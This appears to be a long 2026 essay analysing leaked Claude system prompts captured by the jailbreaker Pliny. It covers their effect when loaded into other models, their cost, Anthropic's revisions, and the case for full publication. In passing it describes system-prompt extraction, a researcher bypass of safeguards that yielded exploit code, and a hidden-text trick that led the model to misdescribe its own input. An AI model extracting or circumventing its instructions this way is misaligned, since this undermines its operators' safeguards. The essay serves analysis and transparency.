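The posted prompt probably did not contribute much to Pliny's jailbreak. Pliny posted the prompt first, but that doesn't show that Pliny used it for the jailbreak, and no report says so. Knowing how Anthropic words its rules might help an attacker a little in arguing with the model, but the rules on weapons and malicious code are also on Anthropic's website. The prompt does not contain the rules for the fallback, which would have made it more useful to an attacker, although SecurityWeek reports that it does.

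### The suspension of 12 June

Two days after the jailbreak claim, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. A casual news reader could have assumed that Pliny was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, and Pliny posts the prompt |
| 10 June | Pliny claims a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
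| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

According to Anthropic, the government issued the order after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

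This account comes from Anthropic, the company the order affected, and it says only that the order "came after" the government learned of the report, which is slightly weaker than saying the report caused it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says the Amazon report prompted the order, but it appears to rely on Anthropic's post. Still, Anthropic had little reason to blame Amazon, one of its partners, if the real cause was an anonymous user on X. Anthropic's timeline mentions neither Pliny nor the prompt. A disclosed prompt would also have been a strange reason for export controls, since Anthropic publishes the core of the same text for anyone in the world to read.

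Anthropic considered the government's concern exaggerated. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier. By this evidence, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new and would score at or near zero on Anthropic's draft scale. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and drew up the scale after the dispute, with partners including Amazon.

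Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 more often.

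## Testing whether the text improves other models

Pliny's file stayed online after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Some users loaded the file into Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available, and announced that they had "revived" Fable 5. Others said they could give cheaper models Fable 5's strengths. Most of their evidence was screenshots.

### The "revival" of Fable 5

BestHub's *Can You Revive Claude Fable 5 in Four Simple Steps?* summarises one popular guide, in which the user loads Pliny's file into Claude Code as the system prompt and selects Opus 4.8. The guide's author asked this setup for a modern, Apple-style landing page and found that the result closely matched Fable 5's promotional style. This is an odd test, since a page that resembles Anthropic's marketing may not resemble what Fable 5 would have made. A Japanese user objected that the text was only a "skin" for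 the model, and according to BestHub the author later confirmed that the whole thing was a joke.

BestHub's *How One Line of Code Revived Claude Fable 5* describes a more careful comparison by the developer Jamieson O'Reilly. He opened two windows running Opus 4.8, one with Pliny's text and one with Claude Code's default prompt, and asked both for the same landing page. The pages looked so different that the article calls one "a completely different species".

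The pages probably did look different, but this doesn't show that Pliny's text made Opus 4.8 more like Fable 5, because there was no page from Fable 5 to compare them with. Pliny's text also replaced Claude Code's own prompt, which Anthropic wrote for programming. Removing those instructions could have changed the page as much as adding the new ones. Opus 4.8 would have produced two different pages even from the same prompt. The small website PixelMind AI gave plain Opus 4.8 and the real Fable 5 one attempt each at two visual tasks, and each model won one.

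BestHub's *Reproducing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and a Prompt* puts the result at roughly 90 per cent of Fable 5's performance, without a test to support the figure. Opus 4.8 was already about that close on some benchmarks. Its ordinary scores on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, as a share of Fable 5's, were:

69.2 ÷ 80.0 ≈ 87 per cent

82.7 ÷ 84.3 ≈ 98 per cent

So the 90 per cent figure could be roughly right even if the text did nothing.

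The same article's title also mentions this performance on consumer graphics cards, but that part is about a different model, a version of Gemma 4 12B trained partly on problems Fable 5 had solved. Training changes a model's weights, so that model's results can't be used to judge the prompt. The same is true of several projects on GitHub's topic page for Fable 5. One is listed with 100 per cent "emulation accuracy" against the model MiniMax M3, but it uses thousands of records of Fable 5's reasoning, not Pliny's text. Those records can't be complete, because developers can see only a summary of Fable 5's reasoning.

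The GitHub user HalalifyMusic offers the most elaborate package, *fable-mode*, and is the most candid about its limits. It combines the posted text with a separate set of working rules, extra skills, a high effort setting and small programs that run a project's tests after every edit. The project page has a side-by-side picture, but the package changes so many things at once that nobody can tell what the text contributed. HalalifyMusic writes that the package gives users Fable's "disposition, not its raw capability", and recommends cutting the text down to its section on behaviour for terminal use.

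Solopreneur Code's *I Found the Leaked Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a more modest attempt, in which the writer copied five rules into NOVA, an assistant that runs inside the note-taking app Notion. The rules cover writing in prose, using memories without announcing them, handling mistakes, avoiding diagnoses and arguing the other side. The writer skipped the parts specific to Claude and reports that NOVA now maintains its position when it is right. The writer didn't test this either, but the claim is small and believable. The list of banned memory phrases isn't in Pliny's file, so the writer probably used asgeirtj's capture.

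### The GreenNode test

GreenNode, a company that sells AI services, published a comparison in which it never gave any model the leaked text. The comparison still looks more like a proper experiment, with a model, a set of cases, three conditions and figures to two decimal places.

GreenNode read asgeirtj's capture as an example of how to organise a large prompt. It identified six kinds of instruction, covering identity, behaviour, trust in different sources, tools, safety and the format of answers. It then wrote a short demonstration prompt of its own with those six parts and compared three ways of assembling it:

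| Version | What the model received | Average input |
|---|---|---|
| One file | All the rules | 671.16 tokens |
| Six files, all joined | The same rules, word for word | 671.16 tokens |
| Six files, selected by task | Only the parts the task needed | 477.76 tokens |

The model was SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which has 135 million parameters and is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. GreenNode ran it once on each of 25 cases in each version, giving 75 records. Selecting the parts by task reduced the input by this much:

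(671.16 − 477.76) ÷ 671.16 ≈ 28.8 per cent

The result is believable but almost inevitable, since leaving out instructions makes a prompt shorter. It also confirms that splitting a file into six saves nothing if the application joins the pieces again. The size of the saving is less certain than the decimals suggest, because the counts include a second attempt on some cases that required output in JSON, a structured data format. Part of the saving could therefore come from needing fewer second attempts.

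GreenNode reports no scores for the answers, so the selected version could have been better, worse or useless. Even with scores, the test would be weak evidence about Pliny's text, which is about 40 times as long as the demonstration prompt and was being loaded into a much more capable model. These gaps matter more than GreenNode's commercial interest. The company has some reason to encourage businesses to build complicated AI systems, but it published its code, and the article advises teams with short prompts to keep a single file.

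### What a prompt can and cannot transfer

A system prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. It can supply facts, set a tone, forbid bullet points or tell the model to check its work, and this works on any model that follows instructions well. Anthropic relies on this too. When it tested Mythos 5.1 in the Claude app, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

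The effect of a system prompt depends on the model. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a study of how well models follow instructions over long conversations, compared models on 50 samples with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Removing the prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro the most, but Llama 4 did about 2 per cent better without it. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found many reports of gains in accuracy, some studies with no measurable effect, and some evidence that giving a model a persona can make it worse.

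A prompt written for one company's model can also work very badly in another's. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes someone pasting an old ChatGPT prompt into Claude, which then produced "next to nothing".

Abilities are much harder to transfer. On 10 June, the programmer 3h4x published a test in which Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each attempted ten tasks three times, with the same one-line system prompt. A program graded the answers. Fable 5 passed all 30 attempts and Opus 4.8 passed 22. The test didn't use Pliny's text, so the text can't explain the gap.

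Three of Opus 4.8's eight failures came from one question, a variation on the well-known bat-and-ball puzzle. In the original, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the ball costs five cents. In this version the bat costs a dollar, so the ball costs ten cents, but Opus 4.8 answered five cents every time. Another failure was an arithmetic error. The other four gave the right answer but put a line of commentary before it, which the instructions had forbidden. 3h4x suspects that this happens when Opus 4.8 runs without its separate space for reasoning, which users of Fable 5 can't switch off. If so, turning that setting on would fix the problem without a longer prompt.

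The sample is small, but it fits what other users noticed. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a tester who was impressed by how methodically Fable 5 tracked down a bug, adding measurements and confirming the fix before declaring success. The tester says Claude Code's prompt contains no instruction to do this.

A model's habits and abilities overlap. A model told to test its code will catch some errors it would otherwise have left in, and its score will rise if it can understand the failed tests and fix the code. Sankrityayan calls the leaked prompt "a rulebook, not a brain", which is about right, though a good rulebook can still improve a model's work.

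### Definitions for tools that don't exist

Most of the posted text describes features of the Claude app, and a copy of the text doesn't include the programs that carry out Claude's tool calls. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives the example of a developer who defines a tool for showing the user a message. If the developer's application has no code to display the message, the user sees nothing.

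Suppose someone loads Pliny's text into another application and asks whether to take an umbrella. The model reads the definition of the weather tool and has no way to tell that the tool is missing. Several things could happen next:

- The model writes the tool call as ordinary text. The application doesn't recognise it, and the user gets a few lines of code instead of a forecast.
- The application recognises the call but has no such tool, so it returns an error. A capable model will usually apologise or try something else.
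- The model carries on past the call and makes up a result. This is the worst outcome, because an invented forecast looks just like a real one.
- The model ignores the definition and uses a tool that the application does have, such as its own web search.

File creation could fail in a similar way. The text includes an instruction to read a skill before starting, but the skills are separate files on Anthropic's computer. One of them covers web page design, so users who asked for landing pages were missing Anthropic's design instructions. The model may then save its work in a folder that doesn't exist or try to present it with a tool that isn't there.

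Smaller parts of the text also cause problems. The date stays 9 June 2026 until someone edits it. Citation tags, which the Claude app turns into links, may appear as clutter elsewhere. A screenshot of Opus 4.8 calling itself Fable 5 proves nothing, because the text introduces the model by that name and Opus 4.8 will probably repeat it if asked.

### The cost of 30,000 extra tokens

Developers pay for every token a model reads. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens adds this much to each request:

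30,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.30

On Opus 4.8, at half the price, the prompt adds $0.15. The application resends the prompt with every message, so in a 20-message conversation with Fable 5 the prompt alone would cost $6.00. People who run the text in Claude Code on a subscription don't pay by the token, but they presumably use up their allowance faster.

Caching makes this much cheaper. A model computes many intermediate numbers for each token in a prompt. The provider can store these numbers and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) cites a report from Amazon's cloud business that caching can cut costs by up to 90 per cent and delays by up to 85 per cent.

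The saving on Fable 5 was about the same. According to the software company MindStudio, the price of reading cached text fell by 75 per cent with Fable 5.1, to $0.25 per million tokens. It must therefore have been $1.00 for Fable 5:

30,000 × $1.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.03

Leaving aside any extra charge for storing the text, the 20 messages would now cost:

$0.30 + (19 × $0.03) = $0.87

3h4x's bills show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first run of the ten tasks on Fable 5 cost $1.88, and the two later runs cost about $1.08 each.

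The stored numbers expire after a while, and they can be reused only up to the first difference between the two requests. Someone who updates the date at the top of a prompt pays full price for everything after it. Caching also leaves all 30,000 tokens of instructions in the model's context, which may affect the quality of its answers.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the input grew, even when the models could find everything they needed in it. Newer models may do better. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a theoretical result that a long enough prompt can reduce the question's influence until a model gives the same answer to different queries. The Claude app's prompt clearly wasn't that long for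 Fable 5, which answered people's questions well.

### Why Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt

On 24 July, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, had already told an audience that these models "want a smaller system prompt". His remark suggests that the models do better with a shorter prompt, but the published result shows only that they did no worse.

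Anthropic found that it had been giving Claude too many rules, some of which clashed. A single request might include one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to work through the conflict first. In the new prompt, Anthropic replaced the instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code.

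Anthropic also now thinks that examples, once the standard way to teach a model to use a tool, keep the newest models from considering other approaches. It deleted duplicate instructions too, though earlier models had sometimes needed the repetition. Pliny's text has many examples and repeated instructions, including a limit on quotations that appears seven times.

This matters for the revival because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that got the shorter prompt, as Shihipar says in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, adds that Anthropic now writes a different prompt for each model and that older models keep the full one. So Anthropic was removing instructions from Opus 4.8 only weeks after users had started adding more than 27,000 tokens of instructions written for a different model in a different app.

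Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5 also warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make Fable 5's output worse. It recommends one brief instruction over a list of every unwanted behaviour. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that a user had Fable 5 review 166 instruction files and got better results after deleting the rules meant for weaker models.

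OpenAI has reached much the same view. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired outcome. Willison quotes later figures for GPT-5.6 showing that, in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut costs by 33 to 67 per cent.

A long prompt can still be justified. The Claude app has many more features than a coding tool, and a model can't use a feature properly without an explanation. Older and cheaper models may also need detail that Opus 4.8 does not, but it should cover their own tools and recurring mistakes. Breunig says many of the rules in Claude's prompt are patches for the quirks of a particular model.

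The length of a system prompt also isn't what makes it effective. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one artificial token to stand in for a whole system prompt, and the token kept about 98 per cent of the original's performance on three datasets. Someone using Opus 4.8 can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internals, but they could try a much shorter prompt in plain English.

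### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would use the same model and tasks and change only the prompt. It should run through Anthropic's API because Claude Code would include its own system prompt even when the tester adds none.

| Prompt given to Opus 4.8 | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| None | How well the model does by itself |
| A few sentences on tone and checking its work | Whether ordinary advice gives the same benefit |
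| The full posted text | Whether the text adds anything to that |
| The posted text without its tool definitions | Whether definitions for missing tools do harm |

The tasks should include some that a program can check, such as repairing code, and some that people have to judge, such as writing a difficult email. The judges should not know which prompt produced which answer. Someone would first have to remove stray citation tags and any mention of Fable 5, since these would reveal the prompt, but should count them separately as faults.

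Each condition needs many attempts. Suppose Opus 4.8 passes about 75 per cent of the tasks and the text is supposed to raise this by five points. A common rule of thumb for the number of attempts per condition gives:

16 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,200

Thirty attempts, as in 3h4x's test, could reveal only a very large difference. The 1,200 attempts should also cover many different tasks, because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Using the same tasks in every condition would somewhat reduce the number of attempts needed. Money isn't much of an obstacle, since reading the full text 1,200 times would cost $180, at $0.15 each time without caching.

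Testing whether the text makes Opus 4.8 more like Fable 5 would also require running Fable 5, but its fallback to Opus 4.8 complicates the comparison. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If a tester missed these switches, some of the work credited to Fable 5 would be Opus 4.8's, and the gap between the models would look smaller than it is. The tester should record each switch and report those tasks separately.

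Wu told Willison that the team at Anthropic doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given prompt edit improves Claude Code, despite having large sets of tests for ability and a growing number for irritating behaviour, such as telling users to go to sleep. Giving Opus 4.8 the posted text would most likely change its tone and layout noticeably, improve its results little or not at all on tasks with checkable answers, and cause some new failures where the text calls for a tool that isn't available.

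## Comparing later prompts and the case for full publication

Pliny's file is useful for comparison with the prompts of later Claude models, though it may be of little use for other models. Anthropic rarely explains why it changes an instruction, but comparing two dated versions shows what it changed and sometimes suggests a reason.

The safest comparison is between two official versions for the same app, because every difference must then come from Anthropic. A capture adds differences that come from the account's settings or the model's mistakes. For instance, the official prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both contain a long block of child-safety rules that Pliny's June file lacks. Someone who compared that file with Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) would wrongly conclude that Anthropic added the block in September.

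New instructions are easier to interpret than deletions. Breunig calls the new rule against saying "honestly" a "hot fix", meaning that Anthropic either couldn't train the habit out of the model or noticed it too late. He followed nine instructions from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 and found that Anthropic trains many of its rules into the next model and then no longer needs them in the prompt. Sometimes the habit returns and Anthropic restores the rule. A missing rule can therefore mean that Anthropic changed its mind, that the model now behaves well without it, or that the rule is now in an unpublished part of the prompt.

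In Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped the rules against encouraging users to keep talking, and any of these explanations could fit. Breunig suggests that the rules had at best made Claude end conversations abruptly and at worst made people use it less. Anthropic kept an instruction that Claude shouldn't ask users to stay when they are ready to stop, which counts against the commercial explanation.

### One model, three prompts

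Anthropic also changes a model's prompt after release. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October version added rules for Claude on children's medicine, under which doses should come from the product's label and never from memory. It also added instructions to write plainly and avoid dashes and stock phrases.

The date of a change is only a hint about the reason for it. Anthropic added a paragraph on politicians and candidates in the same version, four days before the US midterm elections, which suggests that the elections prompted it. But its fullest guidance on helping people decide how to vote came on 9 November, six days after the polls closed.

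The most revealing edit is to the description of Fable's extra safety measures. In July and October, the Opus 5 prompt listed the areas they covered as biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D". The last refers to the restriction on developing language models, which Anthropic had at first hidden from users. The November version, which describes Fable 5.2, lists only biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic seems to have dropped that restriction.

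Pliny's capture of the Fable 5.2 prompt may help explain this. According to 凤凰网, it states that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise accelerator kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. It also tells Claude to doubt its own judgement on such tasks and consult outside documentation. Anthropic may have replaced a safeguard that ran outside the model with one trained into it. This is a guess based on two texts, one of them a capture, and neither text alone would have been enough to make it.

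### The later captures

Pliny posted a capture for each of three later models. The table compares these captures with the June file and the core prompts that Anthropic published.

| Model | Capture posted in 2026 | Captured characters | Published characters | Published length as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | About 120,000 | About 22,000 | 18 per cent |
| Opus 5 | July | About 200,000 | About 22,000 | 11 per cent |
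| Fable 5.1 | September | About 275,000 | About 28,000 | 10 per cent |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 953,659 | 31,881 | 3.3 per cent |

The last share, for example, is:

31,881 ÷ 953,659 ≈ 3.3 per cent

These shares compare only lengths, not how much of the published wording appears in each capture. For Fable 5, that wording made up about 15 per cent of the file, compared with the 18 per cent share based on length.

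Reports of the Fable 5.1 file give slightly different sizes. Pliny said it had more than 270,000 characters, and 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) gives more than 275,000. Penligent lists the file at 269 kilobytes. At 1,024 bytes per kilobyte, that is 275,456 bytes, so all three probably describe the same file. Pliny mocked people who thought the official prompt was complete, saying it was only 10 per cent of the whole, which is correct by length.

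Anthropic's published prompt grew by about 43 per cent between June and November. The captures grew much faster, so the table seems to show Anthropic publishing a shrinking share of its instructions, but the captures don't all measure the same thing.

The Fable 5.2 capture reportedly came from Claude Code, while the published prompt is for the chat apps, so their lengths are not directly comparable. The label "Claude Code" is also doubtful. 凤凰网 describes instructions for phoning restaurants, renewing prescriptions and filing expenses, which would be unusual in a programming tool. In July, Anthropic also said it had cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. The file may really describe Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop app for office work, or combine material from several products.

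The contents differ as well. Of the 953,659 characters, about 196,000 are rules on behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 define 128 tools, and 428,000 are the text of 44 skills. Pliny's June file told Claude to read its skills but didn't include them. Leaving the skills out of the November file gives a fairer share:

31,881 ÷ (953,659 − 428,000) ≈ 6 per cent

Most of the remaining growth comes from tools. The June file defined 18, a July capture had 30, and the Fable 5.1 capture had 46. In the November file, one tool for displaying small web apps has a definition of 37,794 characters, which is longer than the entire published prompt.

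Two people can also get very different captures of the same model's prompt. Another person's capture of the Opus 5 prompt had 135,027 characters, about two-thirds the length of Pliny's. The text Anthropic published for Opus 5 would be 16 per cent of that capture, compared with 11 per cent of Pliny's. The gap could be due to different features on the two accounts or to the model leaving out text.

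### From Fable 5 to 5.1: song lyrics

Willison thinks the most interesting difference between the published prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1 is a long new section on copyright. Claude may not reproduce any part of a song, poem, book or article, even if the user pastes in the lines one by one and claims to have written them. After refusing once, Claude must keep refusing narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

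The rule extends to pictures that Claude draws with code. In one example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request to Fable 5.1 and got the axolotl in almost the same words, which is good evidence that the published text was in use.

Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, since news had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. A rule about what Claude writes could stop it from producing new examples for the publishers to show a court, though it can't change what Anthropic trained Claude on.

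The web search instructions in Pliny's June file already banned quoting lyrics and poems, so Anthropic was worried about lyrics at least 12 weeks before it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic later extended the ban from search results to everything Claude writes, and moved it into the part of the prompt that it publishes. The lawsuit may well have prompted the extension, but it doesn't explain the original rule.

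The new rule is also looser about old works. The June ban had no exception for them, but the September version allows songs and poems first published before 1929 and gives a Shakespeare sonnet as an example. By 2026, US copyright had expired on works published before 1931, so Anthropic either wanted a margin for error or used an old date.

### From Fable 5 to 5.1: ending abusive conversations

Anthropic has reworded its guidance on abusive users several times. In the November 2025 version that Willison (2025) recorded, Claude needn't apologise to an insulting user and can insist on kindness. By June 2026, Anthropic had added that Claude could end the conversation after a single warning. In the published Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should keep working on the problem without becoming "increasingly submissive". That prompt no longer includes the tool for ending conversations.

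Anthropic had used the new wording before Fable 5.1, in its July prompt for Opus 5. A reader who compared only the two Fable prompts would date the change more than five weeks too late.

Anthropic still seems to want Claude to end abusive conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the missing tool, it described two uses. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude should first check that they understand this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude should try several times to redirect the conversation, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. None of this is in the published prompt. According to Fable 5.1, the rules came from a separate block that the app adds when the feature is available.

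If that account is right, Anthropic kept the procedure but increased the number of required warnings from the one in the June version. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished.

Claude's account is not proof, though, because a model can misdescribe its own context. Pliny demonstrated this on the day Fable 5.2 came out. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny hid the phrase "I like turtles" in a part of the message that users don't normally see. Claude twice replied that the message was blank, but when asked to guess Pliny's favourite animal, it answered "turtle". Claude could also describe a rule that isn't there. Its answer to Willison is probably close to the truth, since it was unusually specific and named a tool from the previous prompt, but only Anthropic can confirm the wording.

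Willison built an automated archive that checks Anthropic's pages once a day and summarises each change. He used an OpenAI model for the summaries because he worried that Claude's own prompt might bias its view of the changes. According to one summary, the new wording on abuse replaced the old procedure of warning the user and ending the chat. This is accurate for the published prompt but probably misleading about the product.

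### What developers publish

According to Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Anthropic's public archive of system prompts goes back to July 2024. It covers the core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, with dated revisions. Anthropic leaves out the tool definitions and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

OpenAI and Google do roughly the reverse. The instructions for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, are public, including an order to GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins or pigeons unless they are relevant. The code for Google's Gemini CLI, a similar tool, is open source and includes its system prompt. Neither company was publishing the prompt of its main chat assistant in April 2026, when Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that did.

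OpenAI doesn't seem to guard those prompts closely. When it launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for the instructions several times and got the same text each time. The following month, he found that GPT-5 received a hidden prompt containing at least the current date, even when developers used it through the API with their own system prompt. Another user extracted what looked like the rest, including a setting for answer length.

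xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is harder to classify. In 2025 it was posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, which doesn't fit Willison's later description of Anthropic as the only one. Perhaps he doesn't count xAI as a major lab, or xAI had stopped keeping the collection up to date. The collection already had gaps in July 2025, when Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed several lines of its system prompt, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". That line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Anyone who had checked them to see how xAI was instructing Grok would have missed the instruction that mattered most.

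This publication is voluntary, since no law in force appears to require developers to make their system prompts public. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document general-purpose models for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Neither law mentions the text of a prompt. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give the system prompts of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public. A July 2025 US executive order on federal AI purchases lists disclosing the system prompt as one way for a seller to be open about a model's political leanings.

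### The case for publishing everything

Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, gave the simplest argument for publication in a since-deleted post that Willison preserved. He wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Willison, as a paying developer, wants the same openness: "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model."

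The case for full publication is strongest for rules that affect people's private information. Breunig found that Fable 5.1's unpublished memory instructions forbid storing a user's salary, savings balance or debts, but allow storing their rent, their bank and what they are saving for. 凤凰网 lists further categories that the capture forbids Claude to store, such as immigration status, criminal records and sexual history. Many users would want to know these rules before turning memory on. Anthropic's published prompt omits them, so users have to rely on Pliny or another collector.

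Full publication would also spare researchers from having to judge whether captured prompts are reliable. It would easily settle the questions about the missing child-safety rules, the source of the Fable 5.2 file and the number of tools Claude has. Breunig had to trust a collection of captures to see that Anthropic had replaced a detailed scale for the number of searches with a general instruction to use as many as needed.

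A complete archive of prompts can answer questions that a single prompt cannot. The published Fable 5.1 prompt refers drug users to three harm-reduction websites. Willison ran a script over every published Claude prompt and found that this was the first to include web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. He could not check the unpublished parts of the prompts.

Outsiders can catch mistakes too. The Opus 5 prompt includes a passage for users whose requests to Fable have gone to Opus instead, with an excerpt from Anthropic's June launch post that Claude may quote. The excerpt names Opus 5 as the model that takes over, but the June post named Opus 4.8, since Opus 5 didn't exist yet. Unless Anthropic has also edited the post, it is having Claude give users an altered quotation. The November version still calls the arrangement "very recent", five months after it began.

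### Evasion, copying and constant change

The best argument that publication would help people evade the rules comes from Anthropic. In its child-safety rules, Anthropic tells Claude not to say what triggered a refusal, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". If so, publishing every boundary in the prompt might teach everyone how to reframe around them.

Yet Anthropic publishes that sentence, and the rules around it, on its own website. This isn't necessarily inconsistent with having Claude withhold which words caused a refusal, because someone whose request was just refused gains more from hearing that than from reading a general rule. A few instructions, such as a list of coded terms used by abusers, may be specific enough to deserve secrecy, but that justifies withholding a few lines, not hundreds of thousands of characters.

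Penligent argues more broadly that knowing an agent's tools and rules shortens an attacker's preparation. The practical reply is that secrecy hasn't worked. Pliny posted the Fable 5.1 prompt within hours of the model's release and the Fable 5.2 prompt in just over two hours, so determined attackers can read the text on the first day. By not publishing it, Anthropic mostly keeps it from ordinary users, who don't know where to look or whether to trust what they find.

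Companies also fear being copied, as OpenEvidence did when it sued its rivals. The fear is reasonable. OpenAI built study mode, a whole teaching feature, out of custom instructions, and a competitor with a good enough model could copy such a feature in an afternoon.

This argument is weaker for the large labs. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral already publish the prompts of their coding tools under a licence that lets rivals reuse them. Their advantage lies in their models and the software behind the tools. A small company that builds on someone else's model has much more to lose, because its prompt may be a large part of what it sells. A general duty to publish would hurt such companies most, so it would make sense to apply it first to the makers of the most widely used assistants.

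The last difficulty, a practical one, is that there may be no single text to publish, because, as Penligent points out, the app assembles the instructions from many sources. Anthropic could revise any of them at any time. An outdated page can mislead people who take it for the current one, and xAI's missing line is the clearest example of this.

In 2025, Willison urged xAI to update its public collection automatically each time it deployed a new prompt. The same approach would suit Anthropic, which already stores these blocks as text and uses software to select which ones to include. It could publish every block with its date and the setting that switches it on, and leave out anything personal to a user. The volume would be large, but Willison's archive, which one person built with Claude's help, already keeps up with the part Anthropic releases.
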